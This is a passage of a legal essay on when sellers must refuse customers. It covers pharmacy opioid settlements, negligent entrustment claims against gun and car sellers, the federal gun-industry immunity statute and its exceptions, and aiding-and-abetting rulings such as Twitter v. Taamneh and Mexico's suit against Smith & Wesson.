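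Mealey's *Walmart Agrees To Pay $50M To End Alleged CSA Violations* (2026) reports that the Walmart case closed after both sides agreed to dismiss it. CVS asked the court in 2025 to throw out most of the claims against it, then settled without a trial on October 13, 2026. Claims Journal's *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million* (2026) reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing. The $315 million is about what its pharmacy and consumer business took in per day in 2023.

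None of the three settlements involved a finding of liability, so they set no precedent on how much a company must do with its data. But they require each company to act on patterns that no single pharmacist could see, a duty that section 1306.04(a) does not spell out. CVS had paid $22 million in 2015 and $8 million in 2016 over individual stores in Florida and Maryland, and the government's later case covered conduct before and after both payments. That record is a reason to prefer settlement terms that change how headquarters works over penalties for particular stores.

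### Patients who were telling the truth

A rule that makes pharmacists suspicious will also lead them to turn away people in pain. In November 2018, Barbara McAneny, a cancer doctor who was then president of the American Medical Association, told its members about a patient of hers whose prostate cancer had spread to his bones. A pharmacist took him for an addict and, without calling her, refused to fill his prescription. He went home and, after days of severe pain, tried to kill himself but survived.

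A single case cannot show how often this happens, and there are few good counts of pain patients turned away by pharmacies. The clearest measurement is for buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat opioid addiction. Kazerouni and colleagues (2021) phoned 921 pharmacies in American counties with many overdose deaths, and one in five said they would not dispense the drug. That is a high refusal rate for a medicine that protects people from overdose, though some of those pharmacies may have had reasons other than fear of the DEA.

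When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised its guidelines on prescribing opioids in 2022, it acknowledged that others had misapplied the earlier version. Its examples included pharmacies and insurers that had turned advice about short courses of treatment into fixed limits.

Losing a supply of opioids can itself be dangerous. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) followed more than 100,000 Americans on long-term, high-dose opioids. Overdoses and withdrawal crises occurred at a rate of 9.3 per 100 person-years after a doctor reduced the dose and 5.5 otherwise. Doctors may have cut doses for patients who were already in trouble, which would exaggerate the difference. The study did not look at refusals by pharmacists, but a patient refused by a pharmacist may stop far more abruptly than one whose doctor is lowering the dose.

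Arithmetic makes some wrongful refusals hard to avoid. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 opioid prescriptions are invalid, and that a set of red flags picks out 80 per cent of the invalid ones and 10 per cent of the valid ones. The flags will then mark 16 invalid prescriptions and 98 valid ones:

16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

A pharmacist who refused every flagged prescription would turn away six genuine patients for each illegitimate one. This is the best argument for making inquiries before refusing, and it is also the government's main reply to the chains. Federal law forbids a pharmacist to fill a prescription with an unresolved red flag, but it does not require her to refuse without trying to resolve it. McAneny's patient would probably have got his medicine if the pharmacist had phoned McAneny.

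Walmart set out the pharmacy chains' position in October 2020, when it sued the federal government in anticipation of being sued itself. It argued that pharmacists were in an impossible position because federal officials blamed them for filling doctors' prescriptions, while some state regulators threatened to discipline them for refusing. The courts dismissed the suit on procedural grounds without ruling on this argument.

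When a pharmacist is still unsure after making her calls, filling the prescription carries more legal risk than refusing it. If she fills an invalid prescription, her employer may face a penalty for that one sale. If she refuses a valid one, an Indiana statute protects her as long as she acted in good faith, and the patient would struggle to prove that she did not. Her employer may still push her toward filling prescriptions by measuring how fast she works.

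More time would reduce both errors, because a hurried pharmacist can't properly check whether a customer is honest. When officials announced the three federal settlements, they mentioned a duty to check that pharmacies have enough staff only for Walgreens.

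## Gun dealers and negligent entrustment

A gun dealer knows less about a customer than a pharmacist does. The dealer has a federal form the customer fills in, the result of a background check, and whatever the customer says and does at the counter, but no doctor to call and no database of what the customer has bought in other shops.

Courts mostly judge how a gun dealer used what he knew about a buyer under the law of negligent entrustment, which covers supplying a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. The claim matters more for guns than for other goods because a federal statute bars most ordinary negligence suits over gun crimes but makes an exception for negligent entrustment. Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide for plaintiffs by lawyers at a gun-control group, traces the doctrine to an accidental shooting that reached an English court in 1816. Most later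 cases concern cars.

### The rule in section 390

Many states follow section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. A plaintiff must prove four things:

- The defendant supplied the thing, either directly or through a third person.
- The recipient was likely, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that created an unreasonable risk of physical harm.
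- The defendant knew this or had reason to know it.
- The misuse injured the recipient, or someone the defendant should have expected it to endanger.

Most gun cases depend on the word "otherwise". According to an official comment on the section, it covers people the supplier knows have behaved dangerously before, and people with a "fixed purpose to misuse" the thing. Even an expert marksman is therefore unfit to receive a gun if he has told the dealer that he means to shoot his neighbour. Another comment adds people who are too drunk to take the care that a sober adult would.

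Negligent entrustment covers the recipient's own injuries, so a shop that sells a gun to a customer it knows to be suicidal could owe damages to his family.

### Cars, and the seller who gives up control

A man who lends his car to a friend he knows cannot drive is liable almost everywhere in the United States if the friend crashes. If he sells the friend the car instead, many courts will not hold him liable. They reason that liability comes from the right to control the property. A lender can set conditions and demand the car back, but a seller loses that control once the sale is complete. An Illinois court applied this rule to a father who had sold a car to his son, and found him not liable even though the son had a known drinking problem and no licence.

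The first Restatement, published in 1934, did not say whether sellers counted as suppliers. As *The Negligent Commercial Transaction Tort* recounts, some courts took the omission as a reason to exclude them. The second Restatement added a comment that applies section 390 to "sellers, lessors, donors or lenders", but some courts still excluded sellers. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt section 390 in a suit over a rifle used in a mass shooting, because the shop gave up control of the rifle by selling it.

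Judges have also worried about how far a seller's duty would extend. In 1988 Florida's highest court ruled for a car dealer whose agent had watched a customer drive erratically and sold him the car anyway. The customer promptly hit another vehicle. The court relied on a state law that protected car sellers once they had transferred ownership. But it also doubted that judges could limit such claims to sellers who learned of a buyer's incompetence during an ordinary sale, since dealers might soon be liable for not giving every buyer a driving test.

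Vermont's highest court rejected the control rule a year later. Luella Wilson, an elderly widow, had lent her grandnephew Willard Stuart $6,300 to buy a car. She knew that he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times, and abused alcohol and other drugs. There was evidence that she had told the salesman about the licence and the failed tests. A few weeks later Stuart drank, smoked marijuana and drove the car off a bridge, injuring his passenger, Mark Vince. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue* reports that Wilson was found liable for $950,000 and was fighting to keep her home and savings.

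The trial judge had let the jury decide the claim against Wilson but had decided the claim against the car dealer himself, in the dealer's favor. Mahady (1989), in *Vince v. Wilson*, held that both claims belonged before a jury. He reasoned that the danger comes from supplying a car to someone who can't drive, and is just as great whether that person owns the car or borrows it. Control of the car was only one factor for the jury to consider. Mahady quoted a leading textbook's view that the decisions protecting sellers "look definitely wrong".

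He seems right about this. If anything, a buyer is more dangerous than a borrower, because he keeps the car. The trial judge's ruling was also hard to justify, since it left Wilson, the great-aunt, liable for paying for the car but excused the dealer who sold it, allegedly after hearing from her about the failed tests. But Wilson's position shows why other courts hesitated. She had never owned the car, and if relatives are liable for lending money, a family can lose its house. Goldberg and Zipursky, who treat negligent entrustment as a duty that comes with owning the thing entrusted, would have trouble explaining her liability.

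The plaintiff must also connect the injury to the weakness the supplier knew about. Stuart was intoxicated when he crashed, but the evidence against the dealer concerned his failed driving tests, so it mattered that Vince had evidence that Stuart's inexperience contributed to the crash. In a later Vermont snowmobile case, the plaintiff argued that a shop should have foreseen a drunken accident because it knew the buyer was an alcoholic who had recently relapsed. The judge thought this fell far short of *Vince*, since nobody alleged that the buyer was drunk when she bought the machine or had mentioned any plan to drink.

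### A buyer who could not fill in the form

According to Everytown Law, most states that have considered the question apply section 390 to sellers, but most states that have considered car sales protect the seller. Both can be true because the decisions Everytown Law cites are largely about guns. Florida's highest court, for example, protected a car dealer in 1988 but ruled against a gun seller in 1997.

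On December 14, 1987, Thomas Knapp drank a fifth of whiskey (about 750 millilitres) and a case of beer. He left a bar at about 8:30 p.m., drove to a K-Mart, and bought a .22 calibre rifle and a box of bullets. He then returned to the bar and followed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, as she left with friends. He rammed their car off the road and shot Kitchen at the base of the neck, leaving her quadriplegic.

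The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk. But he also said that Knapp's handwriting on the federal form was illegible, so he had filled in a second form and had Knapp initial the answers and sign it. Kitchen's experts testified that anyone who had drunk so much would have been visibly intoxicated. In *Raoger*, the Texas restaurant case, this kind of inference was not enough to get the plaintiff to a jury. Kitchen had better evidence, because the clerk had seen the illegible form before he handed over the rifle.

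A jury awarded Kitchen $12,580,768. Judge Klein, writing for the appeals court, reversed the judgment in 1995 because no statute prohibited selling a gun to a drunk person. The Florida Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation* (1997). Justice Anstead wrote that guns are so dangerous that anyone who deals in them must take the "highest degree of care", and that obeying every statute does not prove that a seller was careful. Lower Florida courts had allowed similar claims since the 1978 case of the woman who behaved oddly in a gun shop and repeatedly aimed the rifle at the clerk's head.

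K-Mart could point out that Florida does not usually hold bars liable for serving drunk adults. Anstead answered that legislators had expressly limited lawsuits against alcohol sellers but had passed only criminal laws about gun sales. He reasoned that those laws did not show any intent to protect gun shops from lawsuits.

Anstead adopted section 390 but worded the shop's duty more loosely than the section does, as covering a buyer the shop "knows or should know" is intoxicated. He also distinguished a Michigan case in which a man had taken ammunition from a self-service shelf without help. At K-Mart, a clerk had to fetch the rifle and help with the paperwork, so the clerk got a good look at the customer.

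The ruling did not restore Kitchen's $12.6 million. The appeals court had ordered a new trial because the trial judge told jurors that they could treat a breach of K-Mart's own policy against selling guns to drunk people as evidence of negligence. The higher court left that order in place. Keeping such policies out of the argument makes some sense, since otherwise a shop's strict rules could count against it, as the refusal forms did against Walmart.

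### A mother's phone call

On June 25, 2012, Janet Delana phoned Derrick Dady, the manager of Odessa Gun & Pawn in Missouri, and asked him not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. "I'm begging you as a mother," she told him. She said that Weathers was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun from the shop the month before and had tried to kill herself. She gave her daughter's full name, date of birth and social security number, and predicted that Weathers would come in once her disability payment arrived.

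Two days later Dady sold Weathers a gun and ammunition. Within an hour Weathers shot and killed her father, Tex Delana. A court accepted her plea of not guilty by reason of mental disease and committed her to the state's mental health department.

Weathers had passed the background check. Charles Doleshal, one of the shop's principals, testified that he had told his staff never to refuse a customer who passed. Dady recognised Weathers from her earlier purchase and recalled that she seemed "a little nervous and in a hurry".

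The trial judge ruled for the shop, partly because Missouri appeals courts had held that a seller who permanently gives up a car has not "entrusted" it to anyone. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc.* (2016), a unanimous Supreme Court of Missouri disapproved those decisions. Judge Teitelman's opinion relied on the comment that includes sellers and on a 1920 Missouri case that held a shop liable for selling fireworks to two young children. The 1920 case makes the control rule look especially weak, since under that rule the shop would not have been liable because it sold the fireworks rather than lending them.

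Teitelman held that the federal statute barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim but not her claim for negligent entrustment. Because the case had not gone to trial, he took the evidence in the light most favourable to her. The shop settled that November for $2.2 million (KCUR, 2016), so no jury decided whether the evidence was true. In Texas, where negligent entrustment does not cover sales, Delana would probably have lost the entrustment claim whatever she had said on the phone.

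### Two forms with different answers

In May 2009 Julius Burton, who at eighteen was too young to buy a handgun from a dealer, offered Jacob Collins $40 to buy one for him. Collins was a straw buyer, someone who buys a gun for another person and hides that fact. They went together to Badger Guns, near Milwaukee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rare defeat in court 'puts gun dealers across America on notice'* (2015), the shop's cameras recorded Burton choosing the gun, helping Collins with the paperwork and going outside with him to get more money.

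Patrick Dunphy, a lawyer for the men Burton later shot, describes the paperwork in the Wisconsin Association for Justice's *Lessons Learned from the Badger Guns Verdict* (2016). Collins wrote "yes" on a state form to the question of whether he was the actual buyer, but "no" to the same question on a federal form. The salesman noticed, told him that the answers had to match, and let him change the "no" to a "yes". Collins passed the background check, collected the gun two days later and gave it to Burton.

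On June 9 two Milwaukee police officers, Bryan Norberg and Graham Kunisch, stopped Burton for riding his bicycle on the pavement. He shot both of them in the face. They survived and sued the shop.

At the trial in October 2015, Dunphy called the salesman as his first witness and got him to agree that criminals are likely to hurt people with guns and that straw buyers are likely to buy for criminals. Dunphy could then link Collins, who never shot anyone, to a foreseeable shooting. The previous owner of the business, who had trained the salesman, testified that he would have refused the sale at once if a customer had said he was not the buyer. The shop's lawyers argued that the warning signs were less clear than the officers claimed and that the salesman had not meant to make an illegal sale.

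The jury found that Badger Guns had negligently entrusted the gun to Collins and had broken federal law. It awarded $1.5 million to Officer Norberg, $3.6 million to Officer Kunisch and $730,000 in punitive damages, a total of $5.83 million (Insurance Journal, 2015). The shop was expected to appeal, but *Wisconsin Gun Shop to Pay Officers $1M in Lawsuit Settlement* (Insurance Journal, 2015) reports that it settled with the officers in December for $1 million, about 17 per cent of the award.

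The Christian Science Monitor's *Milwaukee gun shop found liable* suggested that the verdict might be an outlier. The evidence was unusual, since few plaintiffs will have a video of the sale and a form on which the customer admitted that he was not the buyer. Badger Guns also had a long record with federal officials, who reported in 1999 that the shop, under an earlier name, led the country in sales of guns that police later traced to crimes. They revoked its licence in 2011.

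Straw purchases fit negligent entrustment awkwardly because the customer at the counter may be harmless. Section 390 covers such sales by including supply "through a third person", but the exception in the federal statute has its own definition, which requires that the person who receives the gun also "use" it dangerously. A federal court in Minnesota has twice held that passing a gun to someone else is not using it. Everytown Law objects, citing a 1993 US Supreme Court decision that a man who traded a gun for drugs had used it. The objection is persuasive, since giving a gun to a person likely to shoot someone is surely a dangerous use of it.

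One of the Minnesota rulings came in the state's own suit against the retailer Fleet Farm, and the suit continued on other grounds. *Minnesota obtains significant policy changes and $1 million settlement from Fleet Farm* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, describes how an employee raised concerns about straw buyers but the sales went ahead. Fleet Farm later used those concerns in staff training as a "pretty obvious" example of what should raise a flag. Walmart's pharmacists had also raised concerns without stopping the sales.

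### What a background check settles

A background check searches government records for things that bar a person from having a gun, such as a felony conviction or a court's finding of serious mental illness. If the search finds nothing, the dealer may complete the sale but does not have to.

The result of a background check is good evidence that the dealer took care over the customer's record. If a buyer has an old conviction that the database missed, a dealer who ran the check has a strong defense against the claim that he should have known about it. But a check could not have revealed what Weathers's mother told Dady, or who would end up with the pistol that the Badger Guns salesman sold. The national system did not exist when Knapp bought his rifle, and it would not have shown that he was drunk.

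Probability theory gives a way to weigh a clean check against a warning sign. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence changes the odds that a buyer is dangerous:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if he is dangerous ÷ chance of it if he is harmless)

Suppose that 99 per cent of harmless buyers pass the background check, and that 80 per cent of buyers who will later kill someone also pass, because they have no disqualifying record yet. Passing then multiplies the odds that a buyer is dangerous by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81. Suppose also that detailed warnings from a parent are a thousand times as common for dangerous buyers as for harmless ones, whether or not they pass. If the odds start at one in 10 million, as for the calm gun buyer in the earlier example, the passed check and the warning together raise them to about one in 12,000. With a loss of $5 million, the expected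 harm is about $400, well above the $60 cost of refusing. Passing the check lowers the odds by only about a fifth, so it does little to offset the warning.

Doleshal's instruction to his staff was wrong, because a shop that never refuses a customer who passes the background check has decided in advance to ignore whatever its staff see and hear.

### Whether shop staff can judge a customer

A shop assistant has no training in psychiatry, and most people with a mental illness never hurt anyone. If shops had to spot dangerous illness, they would make many mistakes, and the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit would be to turn away anyone who seemed odd. The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, filed a brief supporting the shop in *Delana*.

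Part of the evidence in *Delana* is open to this objection. Medical evaluations indicated that Weathers's illness would have been apparent to Dady, but many healthy customers also seem nervous and in a hurry, as she did. The call from Weathers's mother is much better evidence because it did not require Dady to diagnose anyone.

Callers can lie, and a violent man might phone every gun shop in town to stop his former wife from buying a pistol to protect herself. But Delana gave details that a stranger would be unlikely to know, and she mentioned a sale that Dady remembered making. He could have postponed the new sale while he found out more. *Delana* does not require a dealer to refuse a sale because of an anonymous call that gives no details.

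Discrimination is a harder problem. After the Badger Guns verdict, WUWM (2015) interviewed a critic named Clark, who feared that shops would turn away people who had the right to buy a gun. He described a 21-year-old from inner-city Milwaukee who knows little about guns and brings a friend to advise him. Clark questioned whether it should be a red flag if the friend points to a pistol and recommends it, and noted that the officers had used this kind of evidence against the shop. Stan Stojkovic, a criminal justice professor, replied that perhaps gun shops should be troubled by the verdict.

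That doesn't help the 21-year-old. Everytown Law's list of signs of straw buying includes a companion who picks the gun, a buyer who knows little about it, texting while choosing, and large cash payments. An honest first-time buyer could easily show two or three of these signs, and a salesman who is suspicious of young black men will see them more readily in those customers.

Courts have limited the problem by requiring warning signs about the particular buyer. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court rejected a negligent entrustment claim over the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting. The shooter's mother had bought it, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any seller had reason to think she would share it with her son or that he was likely to misuse it. The same year, a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that selling that type of rifle to anyone was negligent. But in 2025 a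 Kentucky judge let a case against a gun shop continue because the plaintiffs alleged that the buyer behaved so suspiciously that another customer considered calling the police.

This requirement protects dealers from liability based only on a customer's age, neighbourhood or diagnosis. A dealer worried about liability can still refuse more customers than the law requires, and those customers may never learn why.

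An unsure dealer can also ask questions before refusing a sale. When Dunphy tested his case on people before the trial, they could not accept that the salesman had asked Collins nothing about the two answers. A few questions would often clear Clark's first-time buyer, who could explain that his friend was there to advise him. A straw buyer can lie in reply, but Collins had already answered truthfully on the federal form.

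## The federal shield for gun sellers and the test for aiding a crime

The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 barred Janet Delana's ordinary negligence claim against Odessa Gun & Pawn. The Act stops most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with guns the companies made or sold. It is an immunity rather than a safe harbour, because a gun maker or dealer qualifies by holding a federal licence and doesn't have to take any particular precaution.

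### The lawsuits that led to the Act

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun makers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors. It argued that the industry was causing a public nuisance, as the Ohio counties later argued about pharmacy chains, and that the city's police, fire department and public hospital were spending money because of it. New Orleans argued instead that makers could have designed guns that only the registered owner could fire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) describes similar suits by plaintiffs representing 30 states.

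Some of these suits made progress. In 2002 Ohio's highest court revived Cincinnati's suit. In 2003 a federal judge in New York found after a trial that the industry had created a public nuisance, but he dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was not entitled to bring it.

Supporters of the Act feared that one successful suit could destroy the industry or raise the price of guns for hunters and people who wanted protection. Senator Larry Craig, the Act's sponsor, called the litigation abusive and said it did nothing to reduce gun crime. Congress also objected to courts deciding how far liability should extend, and warned in its findings that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand it in ways no legislature had contemplated.

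Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that the bill gave gun companies "an immunity no other industry in America has today". Other opponents pointed out that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single suit by a city could name dozens of companies and demand years of policing costs. Feinstein's objection is harder to answer, because a fear of ruinous suits by cities doesn't explain why the Act also stops a family from suing a careless shop. Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment to preserve suits over recklessness and gross negligence. Earlier versions of the bill included it, but the final Act did not.

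There is little evidence about the Act's effects. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 study by Mark Gius, which found that the Act increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on long guns. Gun sales also respond to elections and court rulings, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the Act caused.

### What the Act bars and what it allows

The Act is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It prevents anyone, including a government, from suing a licensed gun maker or dealer, an ammunition seller or a trade association over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. It bars suits for fines and court orders as well as damages. It does not protect unlicensed gun sellers.

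The bar is wider than the Act's stated purpose, which is to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals. The word "solely" does not appear in the bar itself. If a family argues that the killer and the shop were both at fault, the Act therefore still bars the suit unless it fits one of six exceptions:

- A court has convicted the seller of knowingly supplying a gun for certain serious crimes, and a victim of the buyer's crime sues.
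- The claim against the seller is for negligent entrustment, or for negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as negligence in itself.
- A maker or seller "knowingly violated" a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm.
- The claim is for breach of a contract or warranty connected with the purchase.
- A defect in the gun caused the injury. But if someone fired it in a deliberate criminal act, that act counts as the sole proximate cause.
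- The US Attorney General is enforcing federal gun laws.

The limit on defect claims defeats New Orleans's argument in most cases. If a thief shoots someone with a stolen pistol, the law treats the shooting as the only proximate cause of the harm, even if a different design would have stopped him from firing.

The exceptions do not create a right to sue, so a plaintiff also needs a viable claim under state law, according to Everytown Law. A negligent entrustment claim may have to pass two tests. The federal exception applies to a seller who "knows, or reasonably should know" that the customer is likely to misuse the gun, while section 390 of the Restatement applies to one who knows or has reason to know. A shop that knew nothing alarming but should have asked more questions might lose its federal immunity and still win under state law.

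In an ordinary negligence suit, Delana could have challenged the shop's business practices, including its instruction never to refuse a customer who passed the background check. Because the Act removed that claim, she had to show what the shop knew about her daughter in particular. This was not hard for her, because she had phoned the manager herself, but it would be much harder for a family without such evidence. If a shop never trains its staff to spot straw buyers and one gets past them, a jury might well find the shop careless, but the victim may have no claim that the Act allows.

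The police officers who sued Badger Guns won on both negligent entrustment and a breach of federal law, either of which was enough to avoid the immunity. The Act lists helping a customer make a false statement about the lawfulness of a sale as an example of a knowing violation.

### Advertising a rifle to civilians

Lawyers call the exception for knowing violations the predicate exception, because the plaintiff must first show that the company broke another law, the predicate. The exception is easiest to use when that law is about guns. In 2012 a New York appeals court let a wounded student and his father sue a gun maker, a distributor and a dealer. The dealer had allegedly sold a trafficker 87 handguns in a single transaction, including the one used to shoot the student.

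Courts disagreed about whether more general laws fell within the exception. New York City relied on a criminal nuisance statute that applied to anyone who endangered the public. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that this statute was too general. It read the exception as covering statutes that expressly regulate guns, that courts have applied to gun sales, or that clearly concern such sales. The next year, the federal appeals court for the western states held that California's nuisance law did not qualify either. But an Indiana court had accepted that state's nuisance statute in 2007, in a suit by the city of Gary.

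Connecticut's highest court took a broad view in *Soto v. Bushmaster*, the 2019 Sandy Hook case. It rejected the families' negligent entrustment claim but allowed a claim under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which applies to every kind of business. The families alleged that the companies that made and sold the rifle had promoted it for "waging war and killing human beings", and that the killer, who had dreamed of joining the army, chose it because of its military image.

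The companies argued that the predicate exception covered only laws written for the gun industry. The court answered that "applicable" means capable of being applied, and that Congress must have known that states mostly police dangerous advertising through general consumer protection laws. Taken alone, that definition of "applicable" would extend the exception to almost any statute, including the nuisance laws that worried Congress. The court's reading is easier to defend because Connecticut courts had already applied the trade practices law to gun sales, so the law also met the Second Circuit's test.

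The families settled with Remington, the main defendant, for $73 million in 2022, so they never had to prove at trial that advertising had influenced the killer. Proving this would have been difficult because his mother had bought the rifle.

### Laws written to fit the exception

In 2021, New York's legislators took a more direct route by passing a nuisance law that applies only to the gun industry, so that it would count as a predicate statute. The law forbids gun companies to knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. It also requires them to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from being sold, possessed or used illegally in the state. California and New Jersey have also passed laws imposing duties on the industry.

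The industry sued before anyone had enforced New York's law against it. Lawrence Keane, general counsel of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, said the law was "intended to evade the will of Congress", according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law allowing lawsuits against gun manufacturers* (2025). The industry's lawyers argued that Congress had not meant to invite states to pass statutes reviving the nuisance claims it had just abolished. New York replied that Congress had objected to judges and juries inventing liability, and had left elected legislators free to create it.

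Judge Lee ruled for New York in the Second Circuit's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). She found some support for both accounts of what Congress wanted, but concluded that New York's law met the court's 2008 test because it expressly regulates guns. The industry also pointed out that the federal exception requires a knowing violation and proximate cause, neither of which New York's law expressly requires. Lee answered that because the industry was challenging the whole law, it had to show that the law could never validly apply. As a counterexample, she described a suit that would satisfy both laws, against a company that knowingly fails to run background checks and unlawfully sells a gun to a man who then shoots someone.

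New York's law covers reckless companies, but the federal exception is for those that "knowingly violated" a statute, and Congress had dropped Levin's amendment, which would have preserved suits over recklessness. A company that New York accuses only of recklessness therefore has a good argument that federal law bars the suit, though the question is still open. Judge Jacobs agreed with the result but disliked the law, which he said "a mob of public and private actors" could enforce (Courthouse News).

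The day after the ruling, Chicago cited it in a new suit against the gun maker Glock. The City of Chicago's *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) compares New York's law with a similar one in Illinois. Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined on June 15, 2026, to hear the New York case. The denial leaves the ruling in force but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it. Opponents of these suits have also turned to Congress. A draft bill from the same month, the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would strengthen the immunity and require courts to dismiss pending suits that it covers.

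### When helping a wrongdoer makes someone liable

A company can also violate a gun law by helping someone else break it. The Act's examples twice include sellers who "aided, abetted, or conspired". A person who aids and abets a wrong is liable for taking part in it, whereas bars, pharmacies and gun shops are liable for their own failure to refuse a customer.

The main modern authority is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money,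 but had done too little to remove the group.

Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar's partner. Bernard Welch went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery, some of which he melted down in the garage. Linda Hamilton, who lived with him, kept the accounts and took payment from his customers. She recorded income from sales but no payments to suppliers. Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a burglary, and an appeals court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she was not there and may not have known about it.

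The *Halberstam* test requires that the person the defendant helped committed a wrong that caused an injury, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether the help was substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind.

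Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, Justice Thomas accepted that Alassaf's family had met the first two parts. ISIS had committed the attack, and the companies allegedly knew they were playing some role in its activities. But general awareness was not enough, because the third part requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The less directly a defendant helped, the more proof a court needs that the defendant wanted the wrong to succeed.

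The family's case was weak on both counts. The family did not allege that the gunman used any of the three services, or that ISIS planned the attack on them. The companies treated ISIS like a billion other users, and their recommendation algorithms matched its videos with likely viewers in the same way as any other content. Thomas compared the companies to mobile phone providers, which do not aid a drug deal just because the dealers arrange it by phone. If the family had been right, the companies would also have been liable for every ISIS attack anywhere.

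Thomas treated the complaint as mostly about a failure to act, and looked for a separate duty that would have required the companies to act. The family had identified no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers after discovering that they were using its service for illegal ends. Thomas allowed that such a duty might exist in some situations, but said that breaching it would not have turned the companies' distant inaction into participation in the nightclub attack. A plaintiff who can establish a duty to refuse therefore does better to sue for breach of that duty than to argue that the company joined in the crime.

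The reasoning has limits. Thomas said a seller might aid an attack by supplying terrorists with sufficiently "dangerous wares", citing a 1943 case about a company that mailed a customer far more morphine than any normal medical practice would need. He also thought a platform might be liable if it deliberately promoted a particular terrorist group. Justice Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects", a phrase quoted in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies to Social Media Companies*. Two years later, though, the Court relied on the decision in a case about guns.

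### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor. Mexico had only two legal gun shops, both run by the army, but its government estimated that smugglers brought in about 200,000 guns a year from the United States. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only the gun maker Smith & Wesson and the distributor, Interstate Arms, were still defendants.

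The negligent entrustment exception would have helped Mexico little against Smith & Wesson, because it covers suits against sellers and the Act defines makers separately. Mexico relied instead on the predicate exception, which requires a knowing violation of a gun law. Makers can lawfully sell guns through distributors to licensed dealers, but some dealers broke the law by selling to straw buyers, and those guns reached the drug cartels. Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes.

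A federal trial judge dismissed the suit in 2022. An appeals court reversed the dismissal in January 2024, comparing the companies to "a calculated and willing participant" in a supply chain that ended with the cartels. It gave weight to Mexico's allegation that the companies knew which dealers were making illegal sales. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. The Congressional Research Service describes how Justice Kagan dealt with Mexico's three main allegations.

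Mexico's first allegation was that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Kagan objected that Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale that the companies assisted. By Mexico's account, the companies sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms. It was also unclear how much they knew about individual dealers, since the guns passed through middlemen first. At most, Mexico had shown that the companies were indifferent to the crimes, but aiding a crime requires wanting it to succeed.

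Mexico also complained that the companies imposed no controls on their dealers that might have prevented illegal sales. Kagan treated this as a failure to act, like the social media companies' failure to remove ISIS. Finally, Mexico alleged that the companies designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels, for example by giving some guns Spanish-language names. Kagan replied that many law-abiding people also buy those guns.

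On the second allegation, the gun makers differ most from the drug distributor in *Masters*, which had broken federal regulations on suspicious orders. Mexico could point to no similar rule for gun makers. Jackson made much the same point in a separate opinion, concluding that Mexico was attacking "practices that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit*). New York's legislators had by then prohibited some of these practices, so a New York plaintiff could accuse a gun company of breaking its own duty to control sales without having to prove that it had joined in a dealer's crime.

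The ruling left several questions open. The companies had argued that their sales were too remote from Mexico's losses, with eight steps between the two, but the Court did not reach proximate cause, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes. It also did not say what would happen if a maker gave special help to a dealer it knew to be corrupt. GIFFORDS Law Center's *SCOTUS refuses to grant gun industry unfettered immunity in decision in Mexico case* (2025) stresses that companies can still be sued if they break the law.

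Thomas suggested that a plaintiff may need an earlier court finding that the company committed the predicate violation, not just an allegation, which could matter more than any of these questions. No other justice joined him. If the Court adopted that rule, families like those in *Soto* would have to wait for someone else to win a case against the company, and if no prosecutor or regulator brought one, they might never be able to sue.

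### One dealer under both tests

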